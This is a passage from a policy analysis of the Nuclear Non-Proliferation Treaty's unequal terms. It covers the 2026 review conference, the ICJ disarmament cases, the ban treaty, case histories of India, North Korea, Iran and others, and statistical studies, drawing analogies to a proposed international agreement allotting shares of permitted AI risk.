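By the final day, one paragraph was still in square brackets, which mark unagreed text. It expressed concern about breaches of inspection agreements and ended by stressing that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. Viet did not put the text to a decision, so no state formally blocked it. According to the United Nations record, the American delegate said his country had been ready to accept the last draft and accused Iran of holding the members hostage. The United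 States then proposed adopting the section on the review process separately. Russia and China opposed this, and Iran did too, according to Chatham House.

The immediate disputes behind the three failures were about Israel, Ukraine and Iran, rather than the treaty's inequality. The drafts give better evidence of a conflict between the two classes of member. The five were accusing one another of secret nuclear tests and reckless build-ups, yet Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals. The press release *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that the resulting text was weaker than Article VI, which already contains a duty to negotiate. It also alleges "aggressive diplomatic intimidation" by the five. That accusation comes from disarmament advocates, but Chatham House also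 says the five forced the removal of the call for negotiations.

If Iran and the United States had settled their dispute on the last afternoon, the conference would have counted as a success, even though its members would have adopted weaker disarmament commitments than in 2010. Hassan Elbahtimy, who watched the final day, found "widespread indifference" to the draft among the treaty's traditional supporters (Elbahtimy, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026). A government watching an AI agreement should probably pay more attention to what the agreement's review meetings adopt than to whether they adopt anything.

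### The disarmament promise in court

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court gave its advisory opinion on 8 July 1996. The judges split seven to seven on the main answer, so the president cast the deciding vote. The court held that using the weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

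The judges also found unanimously that states have an obligation to pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. Article VI does not contain the quoted words. The court reasoned that the duty is to achieve a precise result by negotiating, so states cannot fulfil it by holding talks forever. Critics point out that the question had not mentioned disarmament, and argue that Article VI requires only an honest attempt. The advisory opinion is not binding, and the judges set no deadline.

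In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding ruling by filing cases against all nine states with nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the defendant has accepted its authority. Britain, India and Pakistan had already accepted it for disputes in general, but none of the other six agreed to appear. Since India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT, the Marshall Islands argued that the duty to negotiate disarmament had become part of customary law, which binds every state.

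The court dismissed all three cases on 5 October 2016. The majority held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed them, because the country had not first made the three governments aware that it accused them of breaking the law. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, which was again decided by the president's casting vote, and nine to seven in the other two. A parallel lawsuit in the United States failed in 2017, when a federal appeals court ruled that American courts cannot enforce Article VI. No judge has therefore decided whether any nuclear-weapon state is in breach of Article VI.

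Latecomers who wanted an enforceable promise of more equal shares of permitted AI risk would need at least two things that the NPT lacks. The incumbents would have to accept a court's authority in advance, and the promise would have to include terms a court could check, such as a specific share and a deadline. The incumbents would have an obvious reason to refuse both, since a court could then order them to give up their larger share.

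### How the five defend their record

The fall in warhead numbers is a serious answer to the charge that the five have ignored Article VI. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986. SIPRI's estimate for January 2026 is 12,187, about 83% lower. The United States and Russia dismantled tens of thousands of weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty required.

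But the percentage depends on the starting date. States had nearly 40,000 warheads when the NPT opened for signature in 1968, and the total rose by more than three quarters over the next 18 years, despite the disarmament clause. The fall since 1968 is about 70%. Most of the reduction came with the end of the Cold War, so it is hard to credit to Article VI. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, also finds that reductions have stagnated over the last decade.

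The five also argue that disarmament depends on security conditions, so states must ease tensions before they can safely give up weapons. The NPT's preamble gives this some support, since it mentions easing international tension to facilitate disarmament. The argument also has some merit, because war might become more likely if only one of two hostile powers disarmed.

In 2026 each power used the argument to say that another should move first. The American representative, Christopher Yeaw, pointed to China's build-up and proposed talks among all five. China's Sun Xiaobo answered that the United States had the largest arsenal and was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities", though most estimates put Russia's arsenal slightly ahead. Russia and China urged the United States to consider Russia's offer to respect the old US–Russian limits for another year.

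The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six non-nuclear-weapon states that includes Brazil, Egypt and Ireland, objected that fulfilment of the disarmament duty "should not be conditioned by a security context". Sethi and Samudra add that the five nuclear-weapon states largely create the security environment they are waiting for. Washington and Moscow each kept thousands of warheads after the Cold War, when their relations were far better than they are now, so it is hard to know what conditions would be good enough.

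Recent conduct makes the five's case harder to defend:

- New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The two countries have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.
- China has added roughly 100 warheads a year since 2023, by Sethi and Samudra's account. SIPRI put its arsenal at 600 or more in January 2025, against about 3,700 in the American military stockpile, so at that rate China would need some 30 years to catch up.
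- All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces, as BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), from a British disarmament think tank, reports.
- Spending on nuclear arsenals reached $118.8 billion in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, takes the figure from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and quotes an Italian member of parliament, Laura Boldrini, who said that some of the new weapons are meant to operate until 2085.

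A government that buys such weapons as insurance may still hope to negotiate them away, but it is clearly not planning to disarm soon. Under the 40/40/20 split, the United States and China could similarly each offer to accept a smaller share of permitted AI risk once the other did, and the latecomers would have no way to make either go first.

### Access to technology

Non-nuclear-weapon states also complain about the promise of peaceful technology. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year the main exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. Their organization, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 member governments. Its guidelines call for restraint in selling equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and since 1992 they have generally required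 buyers to put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection.

Many developing countries object that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which they don't belong, has narrowed a right that Article IV gives them. A strong example came in 2008, when the group, at the urging of the United States, exempted India from its inspection requirement, although India had never joined the NPT and had tested more weapons in 1998. India thus gained access to nuclear trade that other states had been told was a reward for giving up the bomb.

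The exporters reply that Article IV does not entitle any country to a particular plant, and that equipment for making reactor fuel can also make bomb material. They are right about the equipment, but the treaty's negotiators had offered technology as a benefit of membership, and that benefit loses value if the sellers can redefine it among themselves. The dispute has persisted. UNIDIR compared the five agreed conference outcomes and found language on access to nuclear materials and technology in every one.

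This part of the bargain may matter more for AI, which has many more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Even if an AI agreement promised latecomers access to advanced chips and to models below the risk limit, the countries that make the chips could agree separately to restrict their sale, citing the real danger that buyers would use them to train forbidden systems.

### The ban treaty

After the 2015 review conference failed, a group of small and medium-sized countries that had been campaigning about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons stopped waiting for the five to disarm and set out to prohibit the weapons. More than 130 states took part in the negotiations in 2017. None of the nuclear-armed states attended, and the Netherlands was the only one of their allies that did. That July, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the Netherlands voted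 against it. The treaty came into force in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

The ban treaty holds every member to the same prohibition on possessing nuclear weapons, whether or not that member had tested one by 1967. It is the most organised objection to the NPT's inequality so far, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press (2026) reports in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review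 Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, and invited all other states to join the treaty. Consensus is easier to reach without the nuclear-armed states, which did not take part.

Even friendly observers were not satisfied. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a statement to the conference, Libby Flatoff said that the treaty had reinforced norms against nuclear threats and testing but "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". Some supporters would answer that the aim was always to stigmatise the weapons, which takes time. Five years is a short time in which to judge the treaty, but the five states' arsenals and budgets have not moved in the direction its members want.

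The ban treaty's members have not treated it as a way out of the NPT. According to Akira Kawasaki (2026), a Japanese disarmament campaigner, the declaration counts talk that makes nuclear proliferation seem normal as one of the world's alarming developments. These states want the five to accept the rule that everybody else already follows. States without leading AI developers could likewise adopt an equal limit on AI risk, but if the AI powers stayed out, the limit would bind only countries that create little of the risk.

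### Whether members are drifting apart

Diplomats have warned for decades that the two classes of NPT member are moving further apart. Barnum and Lo tested this claim in *Is the NPT unraveling?* (2020) by analysing the statements that countries make at review conferences, which they treat like election manifestos. They used Wordfish, a statistical method that estimates a speaker's position from word frequencies and needs no labelled texts.

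Wordfish assumes that the count of each word in each statement follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The expected count of word *j* in statement *i* is

exp(α<sub>i</sub> + ψ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub>θ<sub>i</sub>)

Here α<sub>i</sub> adjusts for the length of the statement and ψ<sub>j</sub> for how common the word is overall. θ<sub>i</sub> is the speaker's position on the scale, and β<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly the word separates one end from the other. For example, if "elimination" had a β of 0.5, a country at +1 would use the word about 2.7 times as often as a country at −1 in statements of equal length. The researchers estimate all four quantities together by computer, then work out what the scale represents.

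Barnum and Lo interpret their scale as running from an emphasis on non-proliferation to an emphasis on disarmament. They found little evidence that the nuclear-weapon states and the other members were moving further apart on it. This is good evidence against the common story that each disappointing conference pushes the members closer to a split.

It doesn't mean that they agree, since two groups can stay equally far apart for decades. The study also predates the failures of 2022 and 2026. Conference statements may be too repetitive to show a change of mood. *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Arms Control Association) describes delegates at a 2025 preparatory meeting reading aloud "their well-known statements". If a diplomat updates the previous speech, Wordfish will place the country close to its earlier position, even if its government has lost patience.

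States without nuclear weapons are also divided among themselves. *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences*, which applies the text-scaling method Wordfish to speeches at the ban treaty's meetings in 2022 and 2023, finds that some participants treat disarmament mainly as a security problem and others as a humanitarian cause. Membership of a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone helps to predict which view a participant takes.

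### Complaint without departure

Members' complaints have become better organised, whether or not their underlying preferences have changed. Non-nuclear-weapon states have gone to court and written a rival treaty, and three review conferences in a row have ended without agreement. Yet North Korea is still the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

Observers disagree about how reassuring this is. *Three Strikes* (2026), published by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, compares the review conferences with the annual climate summits, which often produce weak texts but keep governments talking within a common framework. Elbahtimy calls the claim that the treaty can do without agreed outcomes "self-soothing", because a treaty's strength also depends on its members continuing to accept it. Wan worries that the NPT will become irrelevant even while keeping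 its members. There are some signs of this. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* reports that delegations in 2026 were smaller than usual and that only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement.

The conference record can't settle why members stay, because complaining is much less risky than leaving. A speech against the five might win a concession, while leaving could alarm a state's neighbours, end its nuclear trade and invite sanctions or worse.

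## Case histories of states that refused, left, disarmed or joined late

A few governments have gone beyond complaining about the NPT and have refused to join, joined late or left. South Africa and Ukraine joined after deciding to give up nuclear weapons they already had.

Most of these governments objected to the treaty's unequal terms at some point, so the objections alone are weak evidence of why each one acted as it did. Better evidence is what a government asked for in return for joining or staying, when it acted, and, where the files are open, what its officials wrote to one another. We would expect a government moved by resentment to have asked for equality and acted when the terms got worse, and a frightened one to have asked for protection and acted when an enemy armed.

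Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, disputes the common view that security explains nearly everything. He argues that domestic politics and norms also matter, because the bomb can serve leaders or officials at home and can symbolize a modern state. Resentment of the NPT fits best with the norms explanation, because a government that sees the bomb as the mark of a great power will object to a rule that forbids it from ever having one.

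### India's refusal

India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China exploded its first bomb two years later. In April 1967 the prime minister's secretary, L. K. Jha, visited Moscow, Washington and London to ask for security guarantees, while India's diplomats in Geneva were criticising the treaty as discriminatory.

A year later, officials who had decided against signing no longer wanted guarantees either. Husain, the diplomat who advised against overplaying the Chinese threat, was worried about offers from abroad and also about pressure at home, where alarm about China would strengthen the demand for an Indian bomb. P. N. Haksar, who had become the prime minister's secretary, wrote in the final instructions that India should judge the treaty "in terms of our interests". As IDSA reads the papers, those interests included keeping the option to build nuclear weapons.

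The instructions told the delegation to propose no amendments to the resolution, avoid delaying the treaty, and abstain in the vote. They make it unlikely that the government's main aim was to defeat a treaty it considered unjust.

But security and inequality are hard to separate here. The treaty would have barred India from having a bomb while letting a hostile neighbour keep one. Indian officials could object to that purely out of self-interest, but they could not have made the same objection to a rule that treated both countries equally.

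### The test of 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. Fear of China does not explain the timing well, because the test came almost ten years after China's first and India did not build an arsenal for more than a decade afterwards.

Sagan puts more weight on domestic politics. Indira Gandhi's government was unpopular and facing a national rail strike. Only a small circle of advisers and scientists took part in the decision, and Gandhi's popularity rose sharply afterwards. *From Independence to the Bomb* (2000), a thesis from the American Joint Military Intelligence College, stresses status instead. According to the thesis, India would gain standing in Asia and the world merely by being able to build weapons, and purely military motives came last.

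Chakma (2005) sets out the rival view that India and Pakistan built weapons for the same reason as earlier nuclear powers, because each faced an acute threat. Some evidence supports this view. During India's war with Pakistan in December 1971, the United States sent an aircraft carrier into the Bay of Bengal, and it was by then on much better terms with China.

These explanations may apply to different stages of the program. China led India to consider building a bomb, ambition and scientific momentum probably kept the work going, and the strike may have affected the date of the test. All of this can be explained without the NPT, which had been in force for four years by 1974 and whose terms did not change that year.

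### The exporters' cartel

India's test changed the rules much more than its speeches did. In response, seven governments founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France had refused the NPT, so its participation meant the group could restrain a seller that the treaty did not bind. The group's guidelines are voluntary, and it decides by consensus.

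Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that competition among suppliers helps determine how fast nuclear weapons spread. When suppliers form a cartel, fewer countries can get what a weapons programme needs, but great-power rivalry makes a cartel harder to maintain. Robichaud's history in Asterisk fits this argument. After India's 1974 test, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries with the potential and incentive to go nuclear, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired weapons since. Alliances and the threat of force also helped limit the spread.

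India faced real but bearable consequences. Canada ended its nuclear co-operation, the United States stopped supplying fuel to the power station it had built at Tarapur, and uranium shortages later kept Indian reactors running well below capacity. The weapons work continued nonetheless, and Indian engineers built a larger plutonium-producing reactor themselves, which started up in 1985.

### The tests of 1998

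In late 1995, a few months after members of the NPT made it permanent, India prepared to test again. The United States detected the preparations by satellite, and Prime Minister Narasimha Rao called off the test under American pressure. The next year, negotiators finished a test-ban treaty that could not take effect without India's ratification, and India refused to sign. A coalition led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party took office in March 1998 after campaigning on a promise to make India a nuclear power, and it tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May.

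On the day of the first tests, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton to explain them. He cited the threat from an overt nuclear power on India's border, meaning China, which had attacked India in 1962 and had since helped another neighbour, meaning Pakistan. In a statement to parliament, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Vajpayee again said national security had guided the decision, but he also complained that the NPT's indefinite extension perpetuated the five states' nuclear weapons. According to the Parliament of India's record, he called India's new status "the right of one-sixth of humankind". Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, complained that year of "nuclear apartheid".

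The letter to the American president and the speech to parliament were each written to suit their audience, so neither settles India's motive. The timing is more helpful. China had had the bomb for over thirty years, but the treaty's extension had just made the 1967 cut-off permanent, and a test ban threatened to end India's option to test for good. India had kept that option open for decades and had a strong reason to use it before it disappeared. The treaty's unequal terms seem to have mattered most to India at this point, as much because of the approaching deadline as because of wounded pride.

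An AI agreement could produce a similar rush. If governments announced that national shares of permitted risk would soon become permanent, a country just behind the leaders would have a strong incentive to train its most dangerous models before negotiating its share.

The United States and Japan imposed sanctions on India. The Security Council told India and Pakistan to stop their programmes and join the NPT, and said that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. The United States had lifted most of its sanctions by the end of 2001.

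### The waiver of 2008

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to reopen nuclear trade with India. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones. It would put 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building under inspection. It also promised to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and to tighten its export controls. Congress changed American law in 2006, and the IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement in August 2008.

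That left the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 member governments, any of which could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. They wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested again, but settled for a restatement of India's moratorium and a promise of consultations. The group granted the waiver on 6 September. France signed a co-operation agreement with India within weeks, and other suppliers followed.

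Defenders of the waiver pointed out that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection and that India had a good record of not passing on its nuclear technology. Critics replied that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for bombs. Both points are fair, but neither answers the complaint that India was rewarded without having to give up its nuclear weapons.

The contrast between India and the United Arab Emirates is hard to defend. The UAE, an NPT member, promised not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium as part of its own nuclear agreement with the United States in 2009, while India, which is outside the treaty, went on doing both.

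A government could conclude from this that a big enough country can wait out a rule. India waited 34 years after its first test for an exception. It had the scientists to manage without foreign help, a large market to offer, and above all a place in American plans for balancing China. Few countries have all of these. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and Bush turned it down in 2006. China later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an older contract covered them, although most other members of the suppliers' group doubted it. Exceptions had started to spread, and whether a country got one depended on which other countries needed it.

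Despite its waiver, India still has no legal standing as a nuclear-weapon state. When it applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, China blocked it on the ground that it had not signed the NPT. No member has left the treaty to seek a similar waiver. Doing so would mean years of lost trade with no assurance of getting one.

With AI, the wait might be much shorter. Suppose India stayed out of a 40/40/20 agreement and exporters stopped selling it advanced chips. The 2008 waiver suggests that sales would resume once Washington wanted India's help more than it wanted the rule. The negotiators could make holding out less tempting by stating in advance how a latecomer might earn a larger share, which the NPT never did for India. The terms would need care, because giving countries a larger share for building more dangerous models would encourage them to do so.

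### Pakistan and Israel

Pakistan's motive is clearer. It lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in the 1971 war with India, and within weeks its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, set scientists to work on a bomb. For years Pakistan offered to sign the NPT if India did. It was evidently willing to accept the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states as long as India did not in effect join them.

After India's nuclear tests of May 1998, the American deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, flew to Islamabad to persuade Pakistan not to test in response (embassy cable, "First Stop -- The Woodshed", University of Maryland Digital Archive). Pakistan tested on 28 May. Clinton ordered sanctions but still called Pakistan "a non-nuclear-weapon state" in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting the Detonation of a Nuclear Device* (1998), in line with the treaty's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon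 status.

Israel built its first weapon in secret around 1967, while surrounded by hostile states that did not recognise it. In 1969 Richard Nixon and Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to join the treaty, and Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons. This gave Israel both the weapons and the American friendship it wanted. The treaty's unequal terms had little to do with its refusal to join.

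### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, after the Soviet Union urged it to and promised it power reactors. It did not let inspectors in until 1992. They soon found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared, and the IAEA asked to see two more sites. In March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice of withdrawal that Article X requires.

North Korea suspended its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the treaty one day before it took effect, and negotiated. Under a 1994 agreement it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, which were never finished. The deal broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty and needed to give only one more day's notice, since it had served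 the rest in 1993. It tested its first bomb in October 2006 and has tested five more since.

North Korea's demands suggest fear and need. It had lost its Soviet protector and wanted energy, aid and a promise that the United States would not attack. It also accused the IAEA of bias, but it never made disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states a condition of staying in the treaty.

North Korea produced its first plutonium for weapons while it still belonged to the treaty, and left only later. A member of an AI agreement could likewise collect chips and trained staff within its allowance, then leave when it was ready to use them. The Security Council imposed no penalty on North Korea for leaving, only for later missile launches and tests. Since then, it has become harder for treaty members to agree even on a statement about North Korea's weapons. Flatoff and Kimball report that a paragraph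 on them was dropped from the final draft at the 2026 review conference, apparently because Russia objected.

### Two states that gave up the bomb

South Africa built six nuclear weapons during the 1970s and 1980s, when its white minority government was isolated and Cuban troops were fighting its forces in Angola. Cuba agreed to withdraw in December 1988. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, had the weapons dismantled, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. He did not tell the public about the weapons until 1993.

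South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons because the threat it faced had shrunk and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. Some historians also suspect that his government did not want to leave the bomb to its successors. Either way, the treaty allowed South Africa to join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it did. Its later governments have persistently criticised the five nuclear-weapon states, partly through the New Agenda Coalition, but they have not reconsidered that decision.

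Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine could not easily have maintained the weapons. But Ukraine could bargain with them, and it gave them up in return for reactor fuel, American money, and a memorandum signed in Budapest in December 1994, in which the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Ukraine joined the NPT on the day the memorandum was signed.

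Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. It is much less clear than people often assume that keeping the warheads would have prevented the war, since Ukraine would first have had to gain control of them, probably against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington. But any government giving up an advantage in return for promises of protection, over AI or anything else, can now cite Ukraine as a case where such promises did not prevent an invasion.

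### Iran, a member under attack

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In the 1980s Iraq attacked it with chemical weapons while other governments did little, and Iran secretly began work on uranium enrichment. Outsiders learned of its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. American intelligence later concluded that Iran had also run a weapons programme, which it halted in 2003. A deal in 2015 limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons normally use.

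On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days. On the day the bombing began, inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

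The attacks destroyed much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites, and Iran has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA put at roughly 440 kg at the time of the attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

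The second war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. A memorandum of 18 June was meant to end it, but the 60 days allowed for a final agreement ran out in August without one. In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT and that its decision would depend on American behaviour. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) lists his conditions for ending the war: a halt to fighting on all fronts, the release of frozen assets and an end to the naval blockade.

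Members of parliament have been more impatient. Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani introduced an urgent withdrawal bill in September, arguing that membership now brought Iran only harm. A colleague on the national security committee, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that senior officials did not want to leave. According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026), he thinks Iran should withdraw only once it has a weapon. His reason, which has nothing to do with whether the treaty is fair, is that merely announcing an exit could do Iran further harm.

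Iran's foreign ministry also complains of unfairness, but of a different kind from India's. Its spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said on 4 October that a member should enjoy the treaty's benefits instead of living under pressure, threats and military attack. Sputnik Iran (2026) also quotes him as saying that Iran is still a member for now and knows its obligations. He claimed that Iran had fully complied, which the IAEA's findings contradict. Yet his complaint has some force, because Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty, bombed inspected plants in Iran, a member. Alongside India's waiver, this is an awkward example of an outsider doing better than a member.

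By 13 November, the American midterm elections appeared to have made another full-scale attack less likely for now, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), but the debate in Tehran continued. Ten days later, according to RIA Novosti (2026), parliament had several withdrawal bills on its register and was still waiting for the country's leaders to decide. Rezaei had earlier linked a possible exit to renewed attacks. So far, the threat of war seems to be driving the debate about leaving the treaty, while fear of the consequences keeps Iran in it.

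### France and China take their seats

France and China had called the treaty discriminatory, much as India did. In 1968 China denounced it as a plot by the two superpowers to preserve their monopoly. But France and China had both tested nuclear weapons before 1967, so they could join as nuclear-weapon states, which India could not.

France and China announced within about two months of each other in 1991 that they would join the treaty, and both did so in 1992. The Cold War had ended, inspectors were uncovering Iraq's secret weapons programme, and South Africa had just signed. China was also trying to recover diplomatically from the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Both countries could have joined as nuclear-weapon states since 1970, so the privileges of that status were evidently not enough on their own to persuade them. Those privileges did make joining easier, because neither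 country had to scrap a warhead or accept compulsory inspections. Each also gained a veto over amendments and a vote at the 1995 extension conference.

Their accession also benefited other states. By most accounts, China had helped Pakistan design a bomb in the 1980s. As a member, it was bound not to help any other state do so, although its exports continued to cause disputes. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and in 2016 it cited the NPT to keep India out of the group.

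A large reserved share could likewise bring a rival into an AI agreement, if the rival already qualifies for it. A 40% allowance would give China a reason to join that a 5% allowance would not. It would not persuade a country in India's position, which would object to the reservation itself.

### Comparing the cases

| State | Status the treaty offered | Main motive | Outcome | Did the unequal terms matter? |
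|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Security against China, with prestige and domestic politics affecting the timing | Never joined; tested in 1974 and 1998; won a trade waiver in 2008 | Yes, especially once the 1967 cut-off became permanent |
| Pakistan | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Fear of India | Never joined; tested in 1998 | Little; it offered to sign if India did |
| Israel | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Survival among hostile neighbours | Never joined; has undeclared weapons | Hardly |
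| North Korea | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Survival of the regime | Joined in 1985; announced its exit in 2003; six tests | Hardly |
| South Africa | Non-nuclear-weapon state | A smaller threat and a wish to end isolation | Dismantled six weapons; joined in 1991 | Not to the decision |
| Ukraine | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Money, recognition and security promises | Gave up inherited weapons; joined in 1994 | Somewhat; it bargained for compensation while Russia kept its status |
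| Iran | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Security and national pride | Still a member; withdrawal bills ready | Partly; it complains mostly of attacks and lost benefits |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | Independence at first, then influence after the Cold War | Joined in 1992 | Yes, in favour of joining |
| China | Nuclear-weapon state | Opposition to the superpowers at first, then diplomatic standing | Joined in 1992 | Yes, in favour of joining |

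None of the seven states offered the lesser status seems to have really required the five to disarm in return for accepting it. India came closest, but only in public. The others wanted protection, money, energy or a neighbour's restraint. For an AI agreement, this suggests that a latecomer's security and economic needs deserve at least as much attention as the size of its share.

Some of the motives in the table are more certain than others. Historians can compare Indian officials' notes with India's speeches, but they have to infer the motives of North Korea's leaders from their conduct and demands. The order of events is usually firmer, but it doesn't prove that one event caused another. India prepared a test soon after the 1995 extension, and might have done so anyway.

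Counting the entries in the last column also doesn't show how often unequal terms matter, because the table includes only states that did something unusual. Robichaud writes that a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s onwards, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the early ones. Those three joined the NPT and have stayed, as have the great majority of states that never came close to having a bomb. A table that included all of these states would be very long, and most of its entries would be uneventful.

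It is hard to know what these governments would have done without the treaty. South Africa might have dismantled its bombs anyway, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola, but it would have had more trouble proving to inspectors that it had done so. India might have tested sooner with no treaty to defy, or it might never have felt pressure to test before a deadline.

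## Statistical studies and survey experiments

Statistical studies give a fairer picture than case histories of how an unequal treaty affects an ordinary member, because they also include the many countries where nothing happened. Researchers usually build a table with one row per country per year, recording whether the country belonged to the NPT, whether it was working on a bomb, and other facts that might matter, such as its wealth, enemies and allies. They then look for patterns across several thousand rows.

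### Who joins a treaty

NPT members sought nuclear weapons less often than non-members. But governments chose whether to join, and those that had never wanted a bomb gave up the least by signing. Their membership would have made the treaty look effective even if it had done nothing.

An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb, and each of them has a 5% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, whether or not it has joined the treaty. The other 80 never start one. Nearly all of those 80 join the treaty, but only five of the 20 do.

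| | Countries that want a bomb | Countries that don't | New programmes expected per year | Rate per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 | 78 | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| Non-members | 15 | 2 | 0.75 | 4.4% |

Non-members start programmes at almost 15 times the members' rate, yet the treaty has had no effect on anybody.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a paper by Danny Bressler published by the American think tank CSIS, describes three kinds of treaty member that are hard to tell apart because their histories look the same in the data. The first never wanted nuclear weapons. The second wanted them but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or in the hope of getting technology, and then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. The third joined under a government with no nuclear ambitions, and a later government that did have them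 realised that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. The treaty restrained the second and third kinds, but every member has a reason to say that it never wanted a bomb.

Records of weapons programmes are also unreliable, because governments hide the programmes. Iraq was an NPT member when coalition forces discovered the extent of its programme in 1991. Arms control experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. A researcher working in 1990 would have missed most of this. Since so few countries have built weapons, changing the dates of two or three programmes can alter a study's conclusions.

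### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most serious attempt to deal with the selection problem, and covers 1970 to 2000. Fuhrmann and Lupu first estimated how likely each country was to join the NPT, using an approach Lupu had developed for human rights treaties. A government's record of joining or refusing many treaties gives it a position on a scale, much as a voting record does for a legislator. That position helps predict whether the government will join another treaty.

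They then matched pairs of country-years (a country in a particular year). Each pair had similar estimated chances of joining the treaty and similar values on other variables, but only one country was in the treaty. If two countries were about equally likely to have joined, a difference in willingness to join cannot easily explain why one sought weapons and the other didn't. Finally, they ran a regression on the matched pairs.

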